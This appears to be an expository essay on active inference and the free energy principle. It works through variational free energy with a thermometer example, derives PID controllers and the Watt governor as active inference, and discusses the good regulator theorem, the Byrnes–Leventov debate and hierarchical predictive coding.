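# Hierarchical generative models, planning and value in active inference

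## Free energy, generative models and active inference

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, act and plan. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how its observations arise, and it revises its beliefs or changes its surroundings so that its observations and model fit together. The neuroscientist Karl Friston began to develop the theory about twenty years ago as an account of the brain, but parts of it are much older. Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference in the nineteenth century. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces the mathematics to Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators, who treated approximate inference in machine learning as minimising a quantity with the same form as the free energy of physics. Friston extended that treatment from perception to action. Da Costa, Parr and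 colleagues (2020) list many applications of active inference in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, including simulations of reading, navigation, eye movements, hallucinations and addictive choice.

### The parts of a generative model

An observation, written $o$, is whatever reaches the agent's sensors. A hidden state, written $s$, is a feature of the world that the agent can only infer from observations. When an agent feels warmth, to take an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the sensation is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and hidden states, which means that it assigns a probability to every combination of the two. It has two factors:

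$$p(o,s) = p(o \mid s)\,p(s)$$

The prior $p(s)$ is the probability of each state before the observation. The likelihood $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the observation if that state holds. The model is "generative" because one can run it forwards, drawing a state from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood, to predict what the sensors will register.

Take a room that is either cold or warm, and a crude thermometer that shows only "low" or "high". The prior probability that the room is cold is 0.3. The thermometer reads "low" with probability 0.9 if the room is cold and 0.2 if it is warm. It now reads "low". Perception, in this vocabulary, is the step back from the reading to the room, and Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, the posterior:

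$$p(s \mid o) = \frac{p(o \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(o)}$$

For "cold" the numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for "warm" it is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Their sum, 0.41, is the overall probability of a "low" reading. The posterior probability of "cold" is 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. One reading has more than doubled the probability of "cold", but "warm" still has a probability of 0.34 because, in the model, warm rooms are common and the thermometer is unreliable.

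Statisticians call the denominator $p(o)$ the model evidence. Its negative logarithm, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, here $-\ln 0.41$, or 0.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero, and surprise grows without limit as the probability falls. Surprise in this sense is a property of an observation under a particular model, not a feeling. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) gives the example of a fish, for which being out of water is a surprising state, though it is an ordinary one for a bird. "Belief" is also a technical term, meaning a probability distribution over hidden states. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* notes that it need not be a belief in the cognitive sense.

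### From surprise to free energy

With two states, the sum for $p(o)$ has two terms, but in realistic models it quickly becomes too large to compute. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown parameters, each with ten possible values, for which the sum has 10<sup>80</sup> terms. Without $p(o)$, an agent cannot compute the exact posterior, because Bayes' rule divides by $p(o)$.

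Variational inference, a standard method in statistics and machine learning, avoids the sum. The agent takes an approximate belief $q(s)$ from some family of distributions that is easy to handle, and adjusts it until a score is as low as it will go. The score is the variational free energy:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ stands for an average over states, weighted by $q$. The agent has access to everything inside the brackets, because $q$ is its current belief and $p(o,s)$ is its model.

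To see what the score measures, write the joint probability as $p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$ and substitute. The term $\ln p(o)$ does not depend on $s$, so it comes out of the average:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(s \mid o)\right]}_{\text{divergence}} \; \underbrace{-\,\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprise}}$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief from the exact posterior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It cannot be negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for any positive number $x$. When we substitute $x = p(s \mid o)/q(s)$ and average over $q$, the left side becomes the negative of the divergence, and the right side is at most $1 - 1 = 0$ because probabilities sum to one. The divergence is zero only when the belief and the posterior coincide. $F$ is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the two are equal at the exact posterior.

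In the example, an agent that sees "low" and leaves its belief in "cold" at 0.3 has a free energy of 1.16. The surprise accounts for 0.89 of this and the divergence for the other 0.27. If the agent moves its belief to 0.66, the divergence disappears and $F$ falls to 0.89.

Outside toy cases the agent cannot make that subtraction. The exact posterior usually lies outside the family from which the agent draws $q$, and Da Costa and colleagues point out that it is then generally impossible to know how tight the bound is. An agent may reach the best belief that its family allows without learning how good that belief is. De Vries interprets the divergence as the cost of a solution, and therefore argues that $F$ is a better yardstick than surprise, because a cruder model that permits accurate inference can have a lower $F$ than a better model that the agent can only use badly. That seems right,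 but this cost is only the error left in the belief. The formula leaves out the time and energy spent on computing, so an engineer who cares about them has to account for them separately.

Because of its name, variational free energy is easily confused with thermodynamic free energy, the energy in a system that can do physical work. Kenny complains that Friston's early papers often conflated the two, and that this misled many readers. Their equations have a similar form, but nothing in the thermometer example depends on physical energy.

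### Complexity and accuracy

The joint probability also factors the other way, as likelihood times prior. Substituting that form gives the second decomposition:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(s)\right]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln p(o \mid s)\right]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, or how far the agent has moved from what it believed before. Accuracy is the expected log probability of the observation under the belief. This form of $F$ is equivalent to the previous one, but it makes it easier to see why a good belief is less than certain. The table gives the values for three beliefs after a "low" reading. It shows accuracy with its sign reversed, as a positive penalty ("inaccuracy"), so that the two middle columns add up to $F$.

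| Belief that the room is cold | Complexity | Inaccuracy | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (the prior) | 0.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.66 (the posterior) | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.31 |

The agent that jumps to certainty explains the reading best but has the highest free energy of the three, higher even than the agent that ignored the thermometer. In *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, Lyons and Gottfried (2026) describe the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity for a taster who expects a Chablis from a cool year and then smells ripe pineapple. The taster can keep the first guess, which keeps complexity low but explains the pineapple poorly, or shift towards a warm year. How far to shift depends on how firmly the taster held the first guess and how strongly pineapple indicates a warm year. Lyons and Gottfried distinguish this revision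 from learning, in which the taster may change the model itself over many bottles, for instance by adjusting the likelihood of pineapple given a warm year.

### Changing the belief or changing the reading

Revising the belief can lower the free energy only to 0.89, which is the surprise of the thermometer's "low" reading. The agent can also switch on the heating. If the thermometer then shows "high", that reading has a probability of 0.59 under the same model and prior, and a surprise of 0.53. $F$ falls from 1.16 to 0.85 if the agent leaves its belief at the prior, and to 0.53 if it also revises the belief. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) describe the choice as one between fitting beliefs to the sensory data and acting so that the data fit the model. In the account of movement that grew out of this idea, a motor command is a prediction of what the sensors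 in muscles and joints will register, and reflexes make the prediction come true.

Once the agent can act, its prior of 0.7 for "warm" works as a target as well as a forecast. If the prior were instead 0.9 for "cold", a "low" reading would have a surprise of only 0.19 and a "high" reading 1.77, so an agent that acted to reduce surprise would cool a warm room. The calculation does not include whether warmth is good for the agent. Baltieri and Buckley therefore add the condition that acting this way serves an agent's needs if its model encodes the states that are favourable to it. Another weakness is specific to a model this small. With the original prior, holding a candle under the thermometer would lower $F$ exactly as much as heating the room, because the model has no variable for the agent's actions.

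### The principle and the theory

All of this assumes a boundary between agent and world. The Markov blanket defines that boundary statistically. It is a set of variables such that, given their values, the states inside the agent and the states outside it carry no further information about each other. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the agent's internal states, and active states, through which the internal states affect the world.

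Da Costa and colleagues interpret a bacterium's cell membrane as its sensory states and the filaments of its cytoskeleton as its active states. They caution that the external states beyond the blanket are not the same as the hidden states in the agent's model, and that an agent may well represent hidden states that correspond to nothing in the world.

According to the free energy principle, any system that maintains such a boundary between itself and its surroundings can be described as minimising a bound on the surprise of its observations. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, present the principle as reversing a familiar question in biology, from what things must do in order to exist to what things must do if they exist. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself explain how to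 throw a ball, and they accept that the free energy principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable.

According to de Vries, the derivation assumes that the states of the system and its surroundings change according to a fixed law plus random noise, that the probability distribution over those states stays constant, and that there is a Markov blanket. Under these assumptions, the internal and active states tend to drift back towards more probable configurations, and so towards lower surprise. Calling this drift inference also requires interpreting the internal states as encoding a belief about the external ones, and de Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not force this interpretation. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational test of one of the blanket conditions, similarly notes that a researcher can calculate $F$ in the same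 way whether or not the organism infers anything, so a well-behaved $F$ is no evidence that it does. How much the principle can establish about planning is disputed.

Active inference is more specific than the free energy principle. It is a theory of how particular agents perceive, act and plan by minimising free energy, and to apply it a researcher must specify a generative model's states, priors and likelihoods. Friston and colleagues place the theory's falsifiable content in these choices. A researcher can hold the theory without the principle. Kenny works out active inference for discrete states using ordinary variational methods, without appealing to the principle. Lyons and Gottfried use active inference to model the behaviour of wine tasters, but do not claim that anyone's brain computes free energy. Parr and colleagues stay closer to the original programme and regard active inference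 as a direct corollary of the principle, though they too say that planning takes "an additional move".

The agent with the thermometer infers one fact about one room at one moment. A more capable agent would expect cold rooms in January and warm ones in July, and might also have to infer the season. Hierarchical models represent this with a higher level that supplies the priors for the level below. Does minimising free energy produce these levels, or does the modeller specify them?

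$F$ is a function of an observation, and Parr and colleagues note that it therefore cannot be used in planning to choose between futures that nobody has observed yet. Researchers instead score courses of action by expected free energy, which explicitly includes the agent's preferences. It is not obvious why the preferences must be explicit here, since a prior was enough to get the heating switched on in the earlier example.

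A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a set-point, the temperature it is set to maintain, and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. Baltieri and Buckley derive a common class of industrial feedback controllers from the minimisation of free energy under a simple linear model. If such a controller counts as an active inference agent, something other than free energy minimisation must distinguish agents that plan.

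## Feedback controllers described as active inference

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers hold measured quantities at a set-point in factories, vehicles and heating systems. Baltieri and Buckley report that PID controllers and a simpler version without the derivative term make up more than 90% of industrial controllers. Biologists have also used PID controllers to model how bacteria and amoebae regulate themselves. These controllers need very little information about the system they control, so they are a good test of how simple an active inference agent can be.

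### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Take a room that should stay at 23 °C. The error $e(t)$ is the set-point minus the measured temperature, and the controller computes the heater's output $u(t)$ from three terms:

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The constants $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ are the gains, which set the strength of each term.

Suppose it is 3 °C outside and the room loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. Holding the room at 23 °C then takes 2 kilowatts. A controller with only the proportional term produces no heat when the error is zero, so the room cools. With a gain of 0.4 kilowatts per degree, it settles at 19 °C, where the error of 4 degrees produces 1.6 kilowatts and the room loses the same amount. Ten times the gain would bring the room to 22.5 °C, which is still below the target,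 and high gains tend to cause oscillation when a heater responds slowly.

The integral term removes the shortfall by adding up the error over time, so the heating keeps increasing while the room is below 23 °C. The room can settle only when the error is zero, and the integral term then supplies all 2 kilowatts. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings.

Engineers also write the same controller in terms of how fast its output changes. Differentiating the formula gives this "velocity form":

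$$\dot u = k_i\,e + k_p\,\dot e + k_d\,\ddot e$$

A dot stands for a rate of change, and two dots for the rate at which that rate changes.

### Deriving the controller from free energy

Baltieri and Buckley start from a generative model with one hidden state, here the temperature of the room. The agent observes the reading $o$, its rate of change $o'$ and its acceleration $o''$. Each is equal to a hidden counterpart plus noise:

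$$o = s + z, \qquad o' = s' + z', \qquad o'' = s'' + z''$$

A second set of equations describes how the hidden state moves. The lowest of them is

$$s' = -\alpha\,(s - \eta) + w$$

and the higher orders have the same form. According to this equation, the temperature returns to a value $\eta$ on its own, at a speed set by $\alpha$, apart from random disturbances $w$. All the noise is Gaussian, and it is smooth enough to have derivatives. Each source of noise has a precision $\pi$, the inverse of its variance.

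The agent's belief is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu$. Free energy then reduces, apart from constants, to the negative log probability of the reading and the state, evaluated at $\mu$. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is half the precision times the squared deviation, plus a term that depends only on the precision, so $F$ becomes a sum of weighted squared errors:

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\pi_z(o-\mu)^2 + \pi_{z'}(o'-\mu')^2 + \pi_{z''}(o''-\mu'')^2 + \pi_w\big(\mu' + \alpha(\mu-\eta)\big)^2 + \dots\Big]$$

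The first three terms are sensory prediction errors. The fourth penalises beliefs that do not fit the assumed drift towards $\eta$. The dots stand for its higher-order counterparts and for the logarithms of the precisions.

Perception is gradient descent on $F$, which means that the agent moves its belief in the direction that lowers $F$ fastest:

$$\dot\mu = \mu' + \pi_z(o-\mu) - \pi_w\alpha\big(\mu' + \alpha(\mu-\eta)\big)$$

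The first term lets the belief track a moving state. The second pulls the belief towards the reading, and the third towards $\eta$.

Action is descent on the same quantity. The action $a$ does not appear in $F$, and can lower it only by changing the reading, a point that *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) also makes about the reflexes that move the eyes. By the chain rule,

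$$\dot a = -\pi_z(o-\mu)\frac{\partial o}{\partial a} - \pi_{z'}(o'-\mu')\frac{\partial o'}{\partial a} - \pi_{z''}(o''-\mu'')\frac{\partial o''}{\partial a}$$

To get from here to PID control, Baltieri and Buckley make $\alpha$ very large (10<sup>5</sup> in their simulations) and let the errors on the assumed dynamics outweigh the sensory errors. The belief then goes almost at once to $\eta$ and stays there, whatever the thermometer shows. They also set all three derivatives $\partial o/\partial a$, $\partial o'/\partial a$ and $\partial o''/\partial a$ to 1. What remains is

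$$\dot a \approx \pi_z(\eta - o) + \pi_{z'}(\eta' - o') + \pi_{z''}(\eta'' - o'')$$

This is the velocity form of a PID controller. The set-point is the prior mean $\eta$, and for a constant set-point $\eta'$ and $\eta''$ are zero. The gains are the sensory precisions. The precision of the temperature reading is the integral gain $k_i$, the precision of its rate of change is the proportional gain $k_p$, and the precision of its acceleration is the derivative gain $k_d$. The precision of the reading is the integral gain rather than the proportional gain because the equation gives the rate at which the action changes, so the action itself accumulates the error.

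Setting the three derivatives to 1 cannot be physically right, because a heater does not change a room's temperature, its rate of change and its acceleration by the same amount. Baltieri and Buckley accept this and compare the assumption to a reflex, which needs only a rough link between an action and its effect. But the controller must still encode that more heating raises the reading, because otherwise descent on $F$ would not determine whether to heat or to cool. The modeller builds this in, or evolution does in the case of an animal.

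### A model that has to be wrong

Real rooms in winter drift towards the temperature outside. The agent's model has them drifting to 23 °C, and this mistake makes the agent act. Suppose the thermometer shows 19 °C. If we set the rates of change in the perception equation to zero, the belief settles at an average of the reading and the set-point, weighted by $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w\alpha^2$ respectively. The table gives the result for three pairs of weights. The last column shows how fast the agent turns up the heating, which is the sensory error times the sensory precision.

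| Weight on the reading ($\pi_z$) | Weight on the drift to 23 °C ($\pi_w\alpha^2$) | Belief (°C) | Sensory error | Rate of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 22.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 99 | 1 | 19.04 | 0.04 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 19.00 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is close to PID control. In the bottom row, the agent has no expectation about how the temperature will change, so it adjusts its belief to match the reading and takes no action.

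Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, conclude that an agent must perceive inaccurately in order to act. The middle row suggests that this is slightly too strong. That agent's estimate is only 0.04 degrees off, yet it turns up the heating just as fast because it gives the small error a large weight. Some error is necessary, but it can be tiny. The essential mistake is in the assumed dynamics, which are wrong for the room by itself. A room with a working controller does return to 23 °C, but much more slowly than the model assumes.

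In the same paper, Baltieri and Buckley simulated an agent that had to bring a one-kilogram block on a frictionless surface to rest at a chosen point. They compared two designs from five random starting conditions. The first used linear quadratic Gaussian control, a standard method that estimates the true state as accurately as it can and computes an action from the estimate. The second was an active inference agent whose model contained an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it down. Both designs reached the target, although the active inference agent's estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate. When they applied an outside force that neither model included, the block drifted away from the target under the standard controllers, while the active inference agents held it in place.

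This result is stronger evidence for integral control than for active inference. Baltieri and Buckley attribute the robustness to the integral term, which their version of the standard controller lacked. They also did not optimise that controller's parameters. An engineer who expected a steady force would normally add an integral term to the controller or have it estimate the force.

### Cruise control and the tuning of gains

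The main demonstration of the PID derivation is a simulated car climbing a constant slope of 4 degrees with a target speed of 10 km/h. The car uses a PI controller, which has no derivative term. At 150 seconds, a force such as a gust of wind hits the car. The generative model does not include this force, but the speed returns to the target after a short disturbance.

Engineers often want a controller to respond quickly to a gust but smoothly to a new target. In the active inference version, different precisions govern the two responses, provided that the prior dominates. Baltieri and Buckley varied the precision of the assumed dynamics from $e^{-24}$ to $e^{-20}$. The response to the gust stayed the same, while a change of target from 13 to 10 km/h took longer at the lower precisions. Earlier control designs also separated the two responses, but here the separation follows from the form of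 $F$.

Treating gains as precisions also suggests a way to tune them, because an agent can estimate a precision by descent on $F$ like any other unknown. If $\gamma$ is the logarithm of $\pi_z$, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[e^{\gamma}(o-\mu)^2 - 1\right]$$

The gain rises when the squared error is smaller than the current precision implies, and falls when it is larger. Baltieri and Buckley simulated 20 cars with poor initial gains, once with fixed gains and once with tuning switched on from 30 seconds until the force arrived at 150 seconds. They measured the error accumulated between the arrival of the force and the car's return to within 0.5 km/h of its target. With tuning, this error was clearly lower and nearly the same for all 20 cars. However, speed and acceleration varied more, since a more responsive controller also responds more to sensor noise.

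Baltieri and Buckley compare their tuning with badly chosen fixed gains, not with any of the tuning methods that engineers use. They also stopped the tuning before the force arrived. This matters because a gust produces large errors, and by the equation above large errors lower the gain, so a controller that kept tuning itself would respond more weakly just when a strong response was needed. They acknowledge the conflict between adapting to noise and resisting disturbances, and propose further priors on the precisions as a future solution.

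### The Watt governor

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed using two metal balls on hinged arms, attached to a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts how the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that works without representations. A computer with the same task would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate an adjustment, whereas the governor works through forces that act on one another continuously, without separate steps.

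Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, derived active inference equations for it anyway. Their governor "observes" the angle of its arms, and its generative model has that angle drifting rapidly to a resting value $\eta$. As before, the belief collapses onto $\eta$, and the action equation becomes

$$\dot a \approx -\frac{k}{I}\sin(\eta)\,(o - \eta)$$

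where $I$ is the flywheel's moment of inertia and $k$ is a constant relating the position of the arms to the engine's torque. The right-hand side is exactly the standard expression for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

The match is exact because Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants to make it so, setting the sensory precision to $k/I$ and the effect of action on the angle to $\sin(\eta)$. The derivation does not produce the swinging of the arms, which has its own equation in the standard treatment. They also point out that one could swap the roles and treat the engine as an agent that controls the governor.

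Baltieri and colleagues describe the governor as active inference without concluding that it makes inferences. They call it a category mistake to look for a generative model inside it, because the noise terms and the huge value of $\alpha$ belong to the observer's description and correspond to nothing in the physical device. Coulomb's law similarly gives the force between two electrons without implying that either electron calculates its distance from the other. They also warn that if virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, the description may explain little about cognition in particular. The same caution seems right for the PID derivation, which proves only that PID control can be described mathematically in this way.

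*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment. A brain might differ from the governor by having a model that it uses to make inferences. The paper proposes testing this claim by checking whether assuming that the system has a model leads to predictions that nobody would otherwise have made. The governor fails this test because Newtonian mechanics already predicts everything it does.

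### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A well-known theorem seems to prove the opposite. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that successful regulation requires making a model, and inferred that a brain must model its environment to succeed as a regulator.

The theorem concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. Regulation is optimal when it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which measures how widely the outcome's probability is spread. Suppose the weather is mild or cold and the heater can run low or high. Low heat in mild weather and high heat in cold weather both give 23 °C. High heat in mild weather gives 28 °C, and low heat in cold weather gives 18 °C. A regulator that matches the heat to the weather always produces 23 °C, so the entropy is zero.

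The proof begins by showing that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state of the system. If it did, shifting some probability towards the outcome that was already more likely overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Mixing actions that lead to the same outcome is harmless but unnecessary. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one action for each state of the system, which makes its action a function of that state.

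In the theorem, a "model" is just a function from states to actions, even one that gives the same action in every state. Low entropy is also a strange standard for a heating system, because a room that was always at 40 °C would meet it. Conant and Ashby allow that other optimal regulators may not be models, but only if they are more complicated than necessary. They also concentrate on regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance, and call regulation by error primitive and inferior. A PID controller regulates by error, so it can respond only after an error occurs. Their example of responding to the cause is a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in its skin register the cold and it produces more heat before any error occurs, so its brain temperature rises without first falling.

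John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, criticised the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), partly because its proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. He first repairs this by letting the regulator see only some data about the system. An optimal regulator without needless variation then behaves as if it had computed the posterior distribution over the system's state and chosen its action from that. This is only a claim about behaviour, since a lookup table could produce the same result. Wentworth states this version for maximising expected utility and is unsure whether it holds for minimising entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for entropy and imperfect knowledge.

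To show that something inside the regulator must be a model, Wentworth adds memory and a change of task. The regulator receives a first batch of data and stores a summary of it. It then receives a second batch, which determines the task, and must act using only the second batch and the summary. Imagine a caretaker who sees the morning sky, writes a short note and learns only at noon whether the job is to heat a hall, dry laundry or water a garden. A note that said "heat the hall to 23 °C" would be useless for the laundry. Wentworth proves that the summary must be equivalent to the posterior distribution over the system's state if it meets these conditions:

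- The regulator acts optimally, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- It has to retain the first batch of data until it acts.
- It stores as little information as optimal action allows.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task requires different actions.

The last condition excludes the PID controller, which has one task and never changes it. The controller does store information about its environment, however. In the room at 23 °C, its accumulated output settles at 2 kilowatts, the rate at which the room loses heat, so an engineer could estimate the weather from it. This fits a general result that Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating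 them. In the PID derivation, the action $a$ carries this information, while the variable defined as the belief, $\mu$, carries none because it stays at 23 °C.

### Four questions about a thermostat

The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the human cortex has a generative model and makes predictions with it. His complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) is about extending this account to everything that regulates itself. To show that it does not help with feedback control, he takes a thermostat that switches on a heater when the temperature passes a set-point, and asks what happens in four cases:

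1. The spring in the thermostat is slightly sticky.
2. Two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate.
3. They control it through an OR gate.
4. The heater can turn on only once an hour.

Byrnes bets that these questions are easy for people who think of the thermostat as a feedback controller, but not for people who think of it as an active inference agent. He gives no answers, but they are not hard to work out. A sticky spring makes the heater switch late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both thermostats call for heat, so if they are in the same room and set to 20 °C and 23 °C, the lower setting controls the temperature. With an OR gate, the higher setting does. If the heater can start only once an hour, the room gets cold whenever it cools too soon after the last start.

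The PID derivation does not answer these questions as it stands, because it assumes smooth actions and linear effects. The natural way to combine two active inference thermostats is to add their free energies. With equal precisions, the sum of the squared errors is lowest at 21.5 °C, which is wrong for both gates. A modeller could correct this by building the gate into the equation that links actions to readings, but would first have to work out what the gate does, which already answers the question.

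Roman Leventov answers Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), but does not work through the four cases. He argues that control theory is a very incomplete tool for brains and trained neural networks, compared with engineered devices, and that it makes no sense to criticise a general theory for not being control theory. That is a fair reason to want a more general theory, but it does not show that this one improves our understanding of thermostats, and Byrnes is right on that narrower point. The derivation did produce a tuning rule, which is more than Byrnes allows, but nobody has yet shown that engineers should prefer it.

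Byrnes also objects to treating perception and action as the same process. After a failed prediction, the agent can learn from the observation what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it has no comparable way to learn which action would have worked. Leventov replies that the two processes are coupled in one system and are worth studying together as well as separately. These positions are compatible, but the derivation supports Byrnes's claim that the processes differ. Perception required only the generative model, whereas action also required $\partial o/\partial a$, which Baltieri and Buckley had to stipulate.

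### Implicit and explicit prediction

These complaints rest on a distinction between two senses of "prediction". A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, which Byrnes defines as producing a signal now that is optimised to approximate a different signal in the future. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that its behaviour tends to bring one about. Byrnes thinks that using the same word for both obscures an important ability that the cortex has and a thermostat lacks, which is to build explicit models and consult them when planning.

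Leventov objects that Byrnes defines neither term. Byrnes does give a usable definition of explicit prediction, but he leaves the implicit kind vague. If the heater broke and the room cooled to 3 °C, a forecaster whose predictions kept failing would revise them. The belief in the PID derivation would stay at 23 °C, and $F$ would rise. By Byrnes's definition, that belief is not an explicit prediction, because nothing in the controller adjusts it to match future temperatures.

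The derivative term is harder to classify. The sum $k_p e + k_d \dot e$ equals $k_p$ times the error that a straight-line extrapolation gives for a time $k_d/k_p$ ahead. So a PID controller contains a crude estimate of the future, though it never compares the estimate with what happens, and an engineer has to choose how far ahead it extrapolates. The distinction therefore has some intermediate cases, but it is still useful.

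Leventov also concedes a point that supports Byrnes. He writes that in a recent formulation of the free energy principle, a system's internal states encode beliefs about its surroundings over the same period, not about the future. He therefore thinks that the principle alone is not a theory of agency, and that active inference is a theory that adds beliefs about the future.

The PID agent has none of those additions. At each moment it computes a single change to its output from the present reading, the reading's derivatives and the set-point. Adding loops that adjust the set-point would not change this unless one of them could represent more than one future. A system can also act on early warning without planning. The cow produces heat before its brain cools, but Conant and Ashby's account does not require it to consider what would happen if it produced no heat. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy,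 in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, treat thinking about what might happen as a step beyond biological regulation.

Suppose the heater will break down tonight unless the controller switches it off for twenty minutes now. Switching it off makes the room colder and immediately raises $F$, so the controller keeps it running. To do better, an agent would have to predict the temperature under both actions and score them before choosing one.

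## From one control loop to a hierarchy of loops

A PID controller holds a system at whatever set-point it is given. A heating timer lowers the thermostat's set-point at night, and the feedback loop then brings the room to the new temperature. In active inference the set-point is a prior, so a modeller can represent the timer as a second level of beliefs that supplies that prior. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, suggests that richer models of this kind could improve on PID control when more is known about what the set-point should be.

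### A model with two levels

Take a small animal that leaves its burrow every night to feed in the cold. The lower level of its generative model contains its body temperature $s_1$, which produces a reading $o$. The upper level contains one slow variable $s_2$, the approach of cold, which is 0 at midday and 1 when the cold is near:

$$o = s_1 + z_o, \qquad s_1 = g(s_2) + z_1, \qquad s_2 = \eta + z_2$$

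The function $g$ gives the body temperature that goes with each value of the upper state. Here $g(s_2) = 37 + s_2$, so the animal expects to be at 37 °C by day and 38 °C before a cold night. An internal clock sets $\eta$. The noise terms are Gaussian, with precisions $\pi_o$, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. If the animal's beliefs have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the free energy is again a sum of weighted squared errors, apart from constants:

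$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\pi_o\underbrace{(o-\mu_1)}_{\varepsilon_o}{}^2 + \pi_1\underbrace{(\mu_1-g(\mu_2))}_{\varepsilon_1}{}^2 + \pi_2\underbrace{(\mu_2-\eta)}_{\varepsilon_2}{}^2\Big]$$

The middle term connects the levels. For the lower level, $g(\mu_2)$ is the mean of a prior and serves the same purpose as the thermostat's fixed set-point. But $\mu_2$ is itself a belief and can change with the evidence, which is why statisticians call such a prior "empirical".

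In the PID derivation, the set-point was the value towards which we assumed the temperature would drift. Here, to keep the algebra short, it is a prior on the temperature itself. Priorelli and Stoianov (2024), in *Dynamic planning in hierarchical active inference*, use both formulations. They note that continuous-time models generally leave out the direct prior, although it is what connects levels in discrete-time active inference.

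Descent on $F$ gives one equation for each belief and one for action:

$$\dot\mu_1 = \pi_o\varepsilon_o - \pi_1\varepsilon_1, \qquad \dot\mu_2 = \pi_1 g'(\mu_2)\,\varepsilon_1 - \pi_2\varepsilon_2, \qquad \dot a = -\pi_o\varepsilon_o\frac{\partial o}{\partial a}$$

The upper level receives only $\varepsilon_1$, the difference between the lower level's belief and the upper level's prediction of it, so the reading does not appear in the equation for $\mu_2$. Predictions therefore pass down the hierarchy and errors pass up. This exchange is called predictive coding, and researchers first proposed it for the retina and later for the visual cortex.

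Parr and Friston (2018), in *The Anatomy of Inference*, explain why messages must pass in both directions between levels. If higher states generate lower ones, each belongs to the other's Markov blanket, so inferring either requires a message from the other. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, reviewed anatomical and drug studies bearing on whether the cortex works this way. They found general agreement that ascending connections carry errors and descending ones carry predictions, but no definitive proof.

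With the upper belief held still, the lower one settles, like the thermostat's, at a precision-weighted average of the reading and the prior:

$$\mu_1 = g(\mu_2) + \frac{\pi_o}{\pi_o+\pi_1}\,\big(o - g(\mu_2)\big)$$

The fraction is the precision of the incoming signal divided by the precision of the updated belief. Stephan and colleagues point out that this form of update holds at every level of the hierarchy for a broad class of distributions, so an error has less effect when the signal is noisy or the prior is precise.

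### How a prediction becomes a movement

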